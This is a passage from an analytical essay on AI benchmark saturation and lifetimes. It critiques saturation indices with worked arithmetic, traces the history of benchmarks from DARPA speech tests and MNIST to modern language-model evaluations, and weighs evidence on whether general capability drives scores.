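The second group has a double name because one can't tell from a curve's shape why it went flat. Systems may have reached the ceiling, the technology may have stopped improving on that task, or researchers may have lost interest. Telling these apart would require a ceiling for each benchmark, which Ott and colleagues did not have. They explain that the theoretical range of 0% to 100% is little help, since guessing gets 50% on a balanced yes-or-no test, and wrong labels can put 100% out of reach. Setting realistic limits by hand for thousands of benchmarks would have taken too much work.

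They used each benchmark's own history as the scale instead. In their maps of progress, the size of a step is

r = (new best score − previous best score) / (last best score − first score)

On GLUE, the first score was 70.0 and the best score by January 2021 was 90.8, a gain of 20.8 points. GPT's rise from 70.0 to 72.8 would count as 0.13 of that gain, and BERT's rise from there to about 80 as 0.35. The steps on any benchmark add up to 1, so a benchmark on which progress stopped at 40% looks as complete as one on which it stopped at 99%.

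So the 35% is not the share of benchmarks that were saturated. Some curves in that group may have started rising again later, as ARC-AGI-1's did, and a curve that grew steadily until it hit the ceiling would be in the first group even though its benchmark ended up saturated. The shapes also give little information about speed. Ott and colleagues compared the curves with three ideal lines of 50 steps each, which suggests that they had stretched all curves to the same length. If so, a benchmark that went flat after one year could look the same as one that went flat after five.

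Their yearly counts give a better sense of timing. Each year, a benchmark was counted as new, producing new best results, producing none, or abandoned for good. New language benchmarks multiplied between 2015 and 2018, and the largest relative gains clustered around 2018 and 2019. From 2019 onward, many language benchmarks across all kinds of task produced no new best result. This is consistent with the rapid saturation of GLUE and SQuAD, but also with a loss of interest in tests that had never caught on.

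*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* overlooks that second possibility. It cites the fact that only half of the language benchmarks had results from three or more dates as evidence that saturation is spreading. But that figure is a total for the whole period, so it can't show a trend. A benchmark with one or two results is more likely to have been ignored than solved, and Ott and colleagues themselves conclude that many benchmarks were never widely used.

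### A saturation index for 60 language benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues used a smaller set and a more exact measure. They read 61 reports in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers presented models between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 benchmarks. They kept text-only tests that appeared in at least five reports and had a reasonably current leaderboard, then added others to fill gaps, for instance in languages other than English. The final 60 were between one month and nine and a half years old. For each benchmark, a team of 23 researchers recorded the top five scores and 14 properties.

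Their index builds on the scores of the best and fifth-best models. If these are s₁ and s₅ on n questions, the calculation is:

- standard error of the gap: SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]
- gap in standard errors: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
- saturation index: exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the models are tied and falls toward 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if its index is at least 0.7. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, 14 of them with an index of at least 0.9.

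Using √n instead of n in the first line greatly increases the index. Suppose the best model scores 94% and the fifth 90% on a test of 400 questions. The sum in the numerator is 0.94 × 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.1464. Dividing by √400 = 20 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.086, or 8.6 points. The gap of 4 points is then 0.47 standard errors, and the index is exp(−0.22), about 0.80. Dividing by 400 instead gives a standard error of 1.9 points, a gap of 2.09 standard errors, and an index of exp(−4.37), about 0.01.

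The same five models' results can therefore show the test to be clearly saturated or clearly unsaturated, depending on one choice in the formula. An ordinary significance test supports classifying it as unsaturated, since the gap is slightly more than 1.96 standard errors.

Akhtar and colleagues shrink the sample size because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. Another argument for this is that scores also vary with the prompt, the settings and the grading software, and adding questions doesn't remove this noise. GPT-5.1's two very different scores on GPQA Diamond are an extreme example. But there is no particular reason to use the square root rather than a larger or smaller correction.

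They tested how much such choices matter by changing the formula and checking how many of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five from "very low" to "very high". Only 11 benchmarks (18.3%) did when √n was replaced with n, and 23.3% did when the number of questions was ignored altogether. Comparing the best model with the third instead of the fifth left 48.3% in the same category. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.92 in all three cases. The index is therefore a fair guide to which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but the finding that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on the formula.

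Akhtar and colleagues describe most of the changes as moves to a neighbouring category. Some are much larger. The paper works through five benchmarks with the reduced sample, and the same figures can be put through the formula with the full one:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Index with √n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (contest mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
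| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | Under 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | Under 0.01 |
| HLE | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | Under 0.01 |

All five change category, three of them by two or three steps. Only LiveBench stays saturated. With the reduced sample, the 11.4-point gap on HLE is 1.23 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so even these models would be impossible to rank. With all 2,500 questions, the gap is almost nine standard errors.

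The data behind the index contain at least one error. An example row lists 564 questions for GPQA Diamond, which has 198. With the listed top scores of 87.7% and 82.9%, the index is 0.88 for 198 questions and 0.80 for 564, so the benchmark counts as saturated either way.

### High values at low scores

LiveBench has the highest index in the table, but the best models score only about 79% on it, which Akhtar and colleagues see as stagnation. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out that the result also depends on which models are compared and how they are tested.

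Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, goes further and takes high index values at moderate scores as a hint that some tasks have a low ceiling by nature. What counts as good writing, for example, depends partly on the reader's taste, which no model can infer from the prompt. Majumdar applied the index to tests of programming, mathematics, question answering and writing. The mathematics tests with a high index all had nearly perfect top scores, but most writing tests had a high index even though their top scores were well below the maximum. Two question-answering tests, Natural Questions and QuAC, followed the same pattern as the writing tests.

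The formula itself produces part of the pattern, although the explanation is plausible. Because s(1 − s) is largest at 50%, the standard error is larger for middling scores than for high ones. With 400 questions and a gap of 4 points, top scores of 94% and 90% give an index of 0.80, whereas 54% and 50% give 0.94. Tests with middling scores therefore tend to look more saturated, even if the models are equally far apart.

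### Age and test size

If benchmarks saturate over time, a larger share of older ones should be saturated. Akhtar and colleagues found that 42.9% of benchmarks under 24 months old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over 60 months. The average index was 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle one and 0.60 in the oldest. The trend is not statistically significant, which is unsurprising in such a small sample. If each of the three age groups had about 20 benchmarks, the 12-percentage-point difference between the youngest and oldest would have a standard error of about 16 points.

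Age matters more in a combined statistical model, which predicts the index from age, test size, popularity, public access, question format and several other properties. Age and test size have the most consistent effects in this model, and on this basis the paper calls age the strongest factor. The model accounts for 88% of the variation in the index, but that figure appears to describe how well it fits the 60 benchmarks it was fitted to, and a model with many terms can fit 60 cases closely without predicting new ones. The simple comparison by age is a safer guide, and it shows a weak tendency at most.

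Larger tests had lower values of the index. Akhtar and colleagues therefore advise benchmark makers to write more questions, which is sound advice because more questions make smaller differences measurable. But the finding is partly circular as evidence that more questions protect a benchmark from saturation, because the index is calculated partly from the number of questions. With the same top scores of 94% and 90%, a test of 100 questions has an index of 0.90 and a test of 10,000 questions has an index of 0.33. The results can't show whether scores on larger tests take longer to reach the ceiling.

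### Lifetimes and snapshots

The AI Index chart and the series begun by Kiela and colleagues follow each benchmark over time, so they can be used to calculate how long models took to reach the human baseline after a benchmark's release. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) adds a third such series, which gives the best score on each of a set of language-model benchmarks from 2020 to 2025. It counts a benchmark as saturated above 90% and also tracks the spread of scores among models from the same period. It reports that the best scores on every major benchmark rose without a decline, but the best score to date cannot fall by definition.

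A study of robot control is unusual in stating lifetimes outright and by a single rule. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when the best control program can be expected to succeed at least half the time on 90% of the tasks. All the tests are computer simulations or sets of tasks for robot arms:

| Benchmark | Lifetime |
|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0, standard tasks | None (saturated at release) |
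| SimplerEnv, Google Robot tasks | 7 months |
| LIBERO | At most 12 months |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised tasks | 16 months |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX tasks | 21 months |
| RoboDojo | Not saturated after four months |

On RoboDojo, the share of tasks on which the best program succeeds at least half the time rose from 11% to 44% in those four months. These lifetimes are short partly because the rule is lenient. A robot that failed half its attempts at every task would meet it, while a language benchmark with a top score of 50% would usually be considered far from saturated. The study has no older benchmarks for comparison, so it shows that lifetimes in this field are short but not that they have become shorter.

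The other datasets don't give lifetimes. Ott and colleagues have dated results but classify them by the shape of progress over time. Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation at a single point in time, as did Deveci and Ataman (2025) in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, which collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported on 52 benchmarks by August 2025. Deveci and Ataman counted a benchmark as saturated if any of the companies' models had scored at least 80%, and 27 of the 52 met this threshold. LiveBench, at 79%, would just miss it despite having an index of 0.99.

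Of the 25 unsaturated benchmarks, 15 dated from 2025, eight from 2024 and two from earlier years. Deveci and Ataman infer that models had passed the threshold on nearly all benchmarks released before 2025, but their data put the share at 73% at most. Ten of the unsaturated benchmarks were released before 2025, so even if all 27 saturated ones were too, models would have passed the threshold on 27 of 37. The data also don't show that saturation has sped up. Older benchmarks have had more time to saturate, so a snapshot would look much the same if every benchmark had always taken two years to saturate.

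A snapshot does set limits on benchmark lifetimes. A benchmark that is saturated at 20 months lasted at most 20 months, while one that is still unsaturated at that age will last longer by an unknown amount, which statisticians call a censored lifetime. In the data from Akhtar and colleagues, more than 40% of the recent benchmarks had stopped separating the top models in under two years, which fits the impression of rapid turnover. But 45% of the benchmarks over five years old were still unsaturated by the same index. Some of those may show wide gaps between models because their leaderboards lack the newest ones, and the sample favours tests that developers had kept using. Even so, lifetimes appear to vary much more than the best-known cases suggest.

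## Why early benchmarks lasted a decade or more

Before the late 2010s, researchers usually built a separate system for each task and trained it on data that came with the benchmark. A program that read handwritten digits could not transcribe speech, so progress on MNIST, a digit benchmark, did not raise scores on Switchboard, a speech benchmark. According to *Datasets*, a textbook chapter by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, MNIST came with 60,000 training images. TIMIT, another speech benchmark, first released in 1988, had only about five hours of recordings, in which 630 Americans each read ten sentences. Developers of parsers, which work out the grammatical structure of sentences, used the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text from the early 1990s. They trained on about 40,000 of its sentences and tested on about 2,400 others.

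People had to label training data by hand, and good collections were hard to get. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes speech and text data, began in 1992 because poor access to such data was holding back research, according to *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman et al., 2022).

Computers also limited what people could build. Hidden Markov models, a statistical method for finding the most probable words in a recording, had existed since the 1960s. But according to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based on archives and 45 interviews, for a long time computers were too slow, and digital recordings too few, to train large ones.

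AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, is their main example. They describe its design as nearly identical to that of LeNet, a network from 1989, but AlexNet had 60 million adjustable parameters and LeNet had 10,000. Its developers could train such a large network because they used graphics processors and had 1.3 million labelled images. AlexNet also used some newer training techniques, so size was not the only difference. Still, the comparison suggests that some early benchmarks lasted because the hardware and data needed to make good ideas work were not yet available.

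Early benchmarks also had few competitors. Senior researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered a language-processing community centred on a few US institutions, in which "everybody knew each other". A results table from ISIP, a university speech research group, lists only six sites in a 1997 evaluation of conversational telephone speech. The best system got 35.1% of the words wrong on Switchboard calls. Having many competitors did not guarantee fast progress, though. The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings that began in 2006, drew 5,169 teams and still took nearly three years to produce a winner.

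### The shared-task practice

Switchboard and TIMIT follow an approach that DARPA, the US defence research agency, introduced in the 1980s to get evidence that its money was producing better systems. Funders had largely lost interest in speech recognition after John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, wrote in 1969 that people seeking money for it relied on deceit and glamour.

Koch and Peterson credit the programme manager Allen Sears with proposing contests on unseen data in 1985, and Charles Wayne with organising the first one in 1987. *Datasets* credits Wayne with the idea as well. In the first contest, a hidden Markov model from the company BBN narrowly beat the only other entrant, a Carnegie Mellon University program based on hand-written rules. A year later DARPA invited five more teams, and the hidden Markov model beat the rule-based system decisively.

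In *50 Years of Data Science*, Donoho (2017) calls this arrangement the common task framework, a term he takes from the linguist Mark Liberman. Every team gets the same task and training data, and a referee scores their systems on test data the teams have not seen. NIST was the referee for DARPA's speech programmes and also dealt with disputes and mistakes. After the March 2000 evaluation, whose recordings became the usual Switchboard test, BBN and AT&T submitted corrected systems, and NIST (2000) added the new results to its record.

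DARPA and NIST regularly repeated their speech recognition evaluations but changed the test before a decade had passed. A chart in *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark* shows the move from read sentences to broadcasts and telephone calls, and a slide from ISIP describes the tasks as "progressively more ambitious and challenging". The Broadcast News series ran only from 1996 to 1999, according to NIST's list of its tests, although the best system still got 13.5% of the words wrong in 1998. Broadcast speech returned in a new series in 2002, according to NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* page. So a government test series could end well before saturation. Switchboard lasted as a benchmark because laboratories kept using the recordings from the 2000 evaluation long after it ended.

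The shared-task practice gave researchers a reason to keep using the same data, since they could compare new results with old ones. It explains less well why systems took so long to match people. In an abstract for the 2011 AAAS meeting, Liberman wrote that DARPA's common tasks began as a guard against fraud but also sped up scientific communication and made it easier for newcomers to take part. The linguist Kenneth Church, quoted in *Datasets*, recalled that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour. These changes should have shortened the lifetimes of benchmarks.

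Historians disagree about how much of modern benchmarking began with DARPA. Koch and Peterson see the agency's intervention as the turning point. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Hardt and Benjamin Recht, gives more weight to the UCI repository, a collection of datasets that the graduate student David Aha put online in 1987. Researchers could download the data and compare their results with earlier ones without a contest or referee. MNIST worked similarly. Yann LeCun, one of its creators, kept an informal list of the best results on a personal website.

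### Why high scores remained informative

A rise in accuracy from 98% to 99% looks small, but it halves the number of errors. Speech researchers normally reported error rates, and so did LeCun's list. These are some of its entries from February 1999, with the accuracy and number of mistakes that they imply for MNIST's 10,000 test images:

| Method | Error rate | Accuracy | Digits misread |
|---|---|---|---|
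| Linear classifier | 12.0% | 88.0% | 1,200 |
| Nearest neighbours (copies the labels of the most similar training images) | 5.0% | 95.0% | 500 |
| LeNet-5, trained on the original images | 0.95% | 99.05% | 95 |
| LeNet-5, trained on distorted copies as well | 0.8% | 99.2% | 80 |
| Several LeNet-4 networks combined | 0.7% | 99.3% | 70 |

Adding distorted copies of the training images raised LeNet-5's accuracy by only 0.15 points but removed about one in six of its mistakes. Researchers could therefore use MNIST to test whether a change to a method helped, even when every method they compared scored above 99%.

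In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) analyzed 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021. They converted each error rate *p* to its log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so that going from 98% to 99% accuracy counts as much as going from 50% to 67%. Even on this scale, improvements tended to shrink as records accumulated. They estimated that, on average, the tenth improvement on a benchmark is only about a quarter as large as the first. Most of the benchmarks had too few records to establish the exact pattern, but shrinking improvements could make a test last longer.

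Liberman's experience with shared tasks, as Donoho reports it, was that error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a limit that depends on the task and the quality of the data. The two findings are compatible if new records come more often as a benchmark ages. With a yearly fall of *r*, the time needed to get from an error rate of E₀ to E₁ is

t = ln(E₀/E₁) / −ln(1 − r)

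*1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reported that the lowest error rate had fallen by about a sixth in a year, from 16.2% to 13.5%. If the error rate kept falling by a sixth each year, a system that gets 35% of words wrong would need almost eleven years to reach 5%. On conversational telephone speech, roughly the same improvement took about 20 years, from 35.1% in 1997 to 5.1% in 2017, although the two results come from different recordings.

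On average, errors halved about every seven years on telephone speech, about every nine years on MNIST between 1998 and 2012, and about every two years on ImageNet between 2010 and 2017. Progress was uneven, and much of the improvement on telephone speech came in a few years in the 2010s. Koch and Peterson's history offers an explanation for the difference between benchmarks. While data and computing power were scarce, several kinds of method had similar accuracy, and each was popular for a time. After AlexNet, researchers concentrated on neural networks, which kept improving as they became larger. ImageNet began before this shift, but most of the progress on it came afterward, so it belongs only partly with the older tests.

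When error rates are low, a benchmark can rank systems only if small differences between them are reliable. Suppose one system misreads 80 MNIST digits and another misreads 70. If each had read a different set of 10,000 digits, the margin of error for the difference would be about 24 mistakes, far more than the actual difference of ten. But both systems read the same digits. If both misread the same 60, only the other 30 mistakes affect the comparison, 20 by one system and 10 by the other, and the margin shrinks to about 11.

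*Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructed 50,000 test digits that MNIST's makers had prepared but never distributed, and used them as a fresh test of nearly the same kind. After 25 years of use, MNIST's error rates were slightly off, but its ranking of classifiers was still broadly reliable. The paper attributes this to comparing classifiers on the same digits.

MNIST measured progress in reading digits for many years, but even a reliable ranking on it was a poor guide to which methods would work well on more varied images. *Datasets* points out that support vector machines, a method that looks for the widest gap between categories, did about as well as neural networks on digits. On LeCun's list, the best support vector machine had an error rate of 0.8%, the same as LeNet-5. This similar performance was one reason interest in neural networks declined in the 1990s, and their advantage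 became clear only on harder tests such as ImageNet.

### Why reuse did not wear the tests out

MNIST's test images and labels were public, and researchers repeatedly used them to decide what to try next. Statisticians had warned against this since at least the 1970s. If researchers keep the changes that happen to raise a test score, some of the gain will come from quirks of that test, and the scores will gradually become less meaningful. By this reasoning, the most popular benchmarks should have become unreliable first.

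Recht and colleagues tested this by making new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten categories, following the original procedures as closely as they could. *Datasets* reports that accuracy dropped by the equivalent of about five years of progress. However, models that did better on the old tests also did better on the new ones, including recent models whose developers had the most time to adapt to the old tests. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slight differences in the images rather than to overuse of the old tests.

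Donoho and Hardt draw different lessons from the success of benchmarks. Donoho calls the common task framework, which has a referee with a hidden test as one of its three ingredients, part of machine learning's "secret sauce". He writes that machine learning has succeeded essentially in those fields that used the framework systematically. Hardt's essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* stresses that researchers ignored the rule about hidden tests and put their test sets on the internet. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and thinks luck was the main reason researchers got away with breaking the rule.

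MNIST and CIFAR-10 support Hardt on this point, since both had public test sets and still ranked systems accurately after years of heavy use. But those systems learned from the same fixed training data. Hardt notes that once developers began to train on large parts of the web, evaluators could no longer tell what a model had already been trained on.

### Use after saturation

Researchers often keep using a benchmark after it can no longer measure progress at the frontier. Hardt describes how developers tried out new network designs on CIFAR-10 because it was small and quick, then tested only the promising ones on ImageNet. This first check needed to expose bad designs, but it didn't matter much whether it could separate the best ones. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10.

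The most popular dataset in the UCI repository contains measurements of 150 iris flowers from three species, one of which is perfectly separable from the other two. Ronald Fisher published the dataset in 1936 to demonstrate a statistical method. Tens of thousands of researchers have used it since, mostly as a convenient example.

MNIST also stayed in use after it became easy for machines. Many ordinary neural networks now misread fewer than 0.5% of its digits, and it is a common first exercise in machine learning courses. According to *Datasets*, many researchers consider it too easy for current work but were still actively using it two decades after its release, several years after systems had roughly matched people on it.

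## The view that general pretrained models are the cause

When researchers built a separate system for each task, a benchmark's lifetime depended partly on how many people worked on it. A pretrained model can attempt almost any test made of text or images, and improving the model tends to raise its scores on all of them. On this view, a benchmark now lasts until the best general models can answer its questions, whether or not anyone is working on it.

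Lifetimes can shorten in this way even if AI progress doesn't speed up. Suppose ten benchmarks come out at once, and each takes a research team four years to solve. Two teams building a separate system for each benchmark would need 20 years to solve all ten, and the average benchmark would last 12. If a single general model improves on all ten as fast as a team used to improve on one, every benchmark lasts four years.

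In this example, lifetimes fall once, when the general model replaces the separate systems, and then stay at four years. Any further decline would need another cause, such as faster progress or higher starting scores. Real benchmarks partly fit this pattern. Lifetimes dropped sharply for those released from 2016 on but did not get steadily shorter from SQuAD 1.1 to MMLU. But systems passed people on SQuAD's exact-match score in January 2018, months before GPT and BERT appeared, so general pretrained models can't explain every short lifetime.

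### From pretraining to agents

BERT's developers first trained a network to fill in missing words in large amounts of text, then trained a copy of it on the labelled examples for each task. Wang and colleagues report that BERT scored 80.2 on GLUE, compared with 63.7 for the best system that used neither multitask training nor pretraining beyond single words. RTE, a GLUE task that tests whether a system can tell if one sentence follows from another, has only about 2,500 training examples. Accuracy on it rose from about 56%, close to guessing, to 86.3% by mid-2019, because models could draw on what they had learned from other text. The same pretrained network also raised scores on question answering, where BERT passed the human F1 score on SQuAD.

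Work on individual tasks still mattered at this stage. Developers had to train a separate copy of the model for each task. Progress on GLUE's pronoun task, for instance, depended on a way of generating extra training examples.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could attempt a new task after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt. Benchmarks therefore no longer needed a training set, and developers could test a new model on dozens of them without adapting it to each. GPT-3 itself was far from saturating MMLU and solved none of ARC-AGI-1's puzzles.

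Developers next trained models on instructions paired with good responses, so that a user could simply state the task. By 2023 the best scores were close to the human baselines on MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag and HumanEval, which cover academic knowledge, arithmetic, everyday situations and programming. David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* combines scores on MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, GPQA Diamond and MATH (a set of contest problems) into one scale. The weakest of its 19 models is at 0 and the strongest is at 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo is at 14, GPT-4 at 58 and GPT-4o at 86.

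OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of a model trained to reason at length before answering, is at the top of Krakauer's scale. In December 2024 a later OpenAI reasoning model, o3, sharply raised the best scores on three tests with very little content in common: GPQA Diamond (science questions), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and FrontierMath (mathematics problems).

The latest step is the agent, a model that works through a task in stages and uses tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, which both require this kind of work, have more than doubled.

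In a 2026 Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham groups these changes into three waves. Around the time of GPT-4, models became able to do most of the easier question-answering and language tasks. Reasoning models then saturated some mathematics benchmarks, and more recently coding agents began to complete tasks that benchmark makers had expected to be hard. Burnham presents this as a rough history to reassure people who think benchmarks are doomed, since researchers found harder tests after each earlier wave.

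The podcast also includes an example of saturation before outsiders could work on a test. In MirrorCode, a model gets a program's documentation and can run the program, but can't see its source code. It must write a new program that behaves identically. Tom Adamczewski, who leads the work on MirrorCode, said that models had saturated many of the tasks from the project's early phase before the benchmark's release. The developers of those models could not have been working on MirrorCode, though they had certainly been working on programming.

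### How closely scores move together

If general ability determines most scores, a model that does well on one benchmark should also do well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which are 1 if two benchmarks rank models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across about 15 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicted its rank in other categories nearly as well as its rank within the same category.

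Principal component analysis extends this idea to a whole table of scores. The first component is the weighted combination of benchmarks that captures the most variation between models. The second captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. With ten unrelated benchmarks, the first component would account for about a tenth of the variation, or a little more by chance.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied the method to 77 models that had only been pretrained. The eight benchmarks covered knowledge, common sense, arithmetic, programming and other skills, yet the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Later studies used newer models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed benchmarks created since 2023. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation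 of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used factor analysis, a closely related method. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and analysed the largest sets of models and benchmarks with no missing scores.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the first component or factor | Share with more components |
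|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% | About 97% with three |
| Epoch AI | Not stated | Not stated | About 50% | Not stated |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% | 97% with two |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | One factor only |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | 78% to 90% | 91% to 98% with two |

An older study by Ilić and Gignac has the largest sample, with 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Krakauer reports that its general factor explains about 66% of the variance in scores, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos report 85%. Ruan and colleagues credit the 85% to a separate paper by Ilić alone, so 66% is probably the right figure for the 591 models.

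The highest shares in the table come from very small samples. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had scores for only 23% of possible model-benchmark pairs, and just six models had scores on all 13 benchmarks in their widest block. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that *n* models can reveal at most *n* − 1 dimensions of ability, so six models can show no more than five, however many abilities the 13 benchmarks test. This kind of analysis also can't detect an ability that none of the chosen benchmarks measures. Epoch AI's share of about 50% has a different weakness, because the analysis used estimates in place of many missing scores.

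Predicting unknown scores is a harder test than summarising known ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used five benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, HLE, ARC-AGI-1, the harder MMLU variant MMLU-Pro, and ratings from the programming contest site Codeforces) to estimate each model's other published scores. Half of the estimates were within 3.93 points of the real score. For 27 models, they also predicted each one's results from five of its own scores and the results of earlier models, with a median error of 4.83 points. Ruan and colleagues fitted a formula only to weaker models, then used it to predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from simpler, non-agent tests. If a model's score on a benchmark can be predicted from its scores on other benchmarks, work aimed at that one benchmark probably made little difference.

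Some of these correlations could arise because scores on all the benchmarks rise over time. Error rates on Switchboard and ImageNet both fell during the 2010s even though different systems were used, so two benchmarks can improve together without a shared model. Krakauer checked for this by subtracting the score expected for each model's release date from its actual score. The average correlation between his five benchmarks fell only from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. At least among these 19 models, those that beat the expected score for their release date on one benchmark therefore tended to do so on the others too.

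Differences in size probably explain part of what remains, since a small model usually does worse than a large one of the same age on almost everything. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, which supports the idea that a larger training run raises many scores at once. But saturation depends only on frontier models, which are much more alike than the models in these samples. Epoch AI warns that correlations tend to be higher when the models span many years, so the figures may overstate how closely scores move together at the frontier.

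### Differences between domains

The main objection is that models are not equally good at everything, and some benchmarks stay hard while others saturate. In Epoch AI's analysis, the second component gives high weights to tests of agents, such as OSWorld, and negative weights to tests of vision and to FrontierMath's hardest problems. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 scores lowest, so Burnham named the component "Claudiness". The component is only borderline significant, but four of the five highest-scoring models on Zeng and Papailiopoulos' second component are also Claude models. That component reflects somewhat different skills, contrasting programming and long documents with contest mathematics and web search by agents.

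Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found similar differences in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where they tried to predict 1,324 scores from a single capability number for each of 179 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Google's Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

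This work underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of model capability estimated from scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which show whether a model is unusually strong or weak in a field. The method makes every index rise at the same overall pace as the general one, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, so the indices can't show whether benchmarks in one field saturate sooner than those in another.

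Arithmetic mostly explains Krakauer's further evidence of specialisation. After he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between his benchmarks were negative, which he interprets as a sign of specialised abilities hidden beneath the general one. But when five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, what remains of a model's scores must add up to about zero, so a high remainder on one benchmark requires low ones on others. The average correlation would then be about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, even without any specialisation, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. MATH still correlated positively with GPQA Diamond, and GSM8K with HumanEval, and these pairs may be more informative.

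He also reports that the first component's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived. The 64% figure is based on four models, too few to establish a change. When he added models to the analysis one at a time in order of release, the share fell only from a peak of 95.5% to 93.3%.

Some benchmarks remained unsaturated after a general advance, as ARC-AGI-1 did after GPT-4 and GPQA Diamond did after o1, though some mathematics tests did not. Burnham describes a similar contrast between two benchmarks of paid work. Models are close to saturating OpenAI's GDPval, which consists of self-contained office tasks. They are far from producing acceptable work on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects that mostly involve images, video or other media.

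How hard a benchmark is for people is a poor guide to how long models will take to saturate it. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed groups of people on Ho and colleagues' scale, average people ranked above experts tested in their own field. The average people had mostly taken tests of common sense and simple puzzles, which are easy for people but were hard for models. The ranking made sense only after the lab dropped eight of the 38 benchmarks.

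Supporters of the general-model view can reply that differences between domains are small compared with what models share. The single capability number in Ho and colleagues' study accounts for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Specialisation may even shorten benchmarks' lifetimes, because the best score on each comes from whichever model is strongest in that field. If Claude leads in programming and Gemini in vision, tests in both fields saturate sooner than they would if either model were the only one.

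Benchmarks can also last for very different lengths of time even if scores on all of them depend on a single general ability. Epoch AI plots the expected score on each benchmark against the ECI. On some benchmarks the curve is steep, so a small gain in general capability takes scores from low to high, and on others it rises gradually, so the benchmark can last longer.

The reply works less well for benchmarks on which a general advance barely raises scores. General models eventually did well on ARC-AGI-1, but only after developers found a new way to train them. If supporters can say of every unsolved benchmark that the next such advance will solve it, no result could contradict the view. The view would be easier to test if they predicted which benchmarks the next kind of model will saturate.

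### One ability or many

A shared component can arise in two ways, which Burnham calls "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, a single ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises every score. In a contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for a contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. He considers developers' heavy spending on training tasks for particular industries stronger evidence, though models might still apply much of what they learn in one industry to others.

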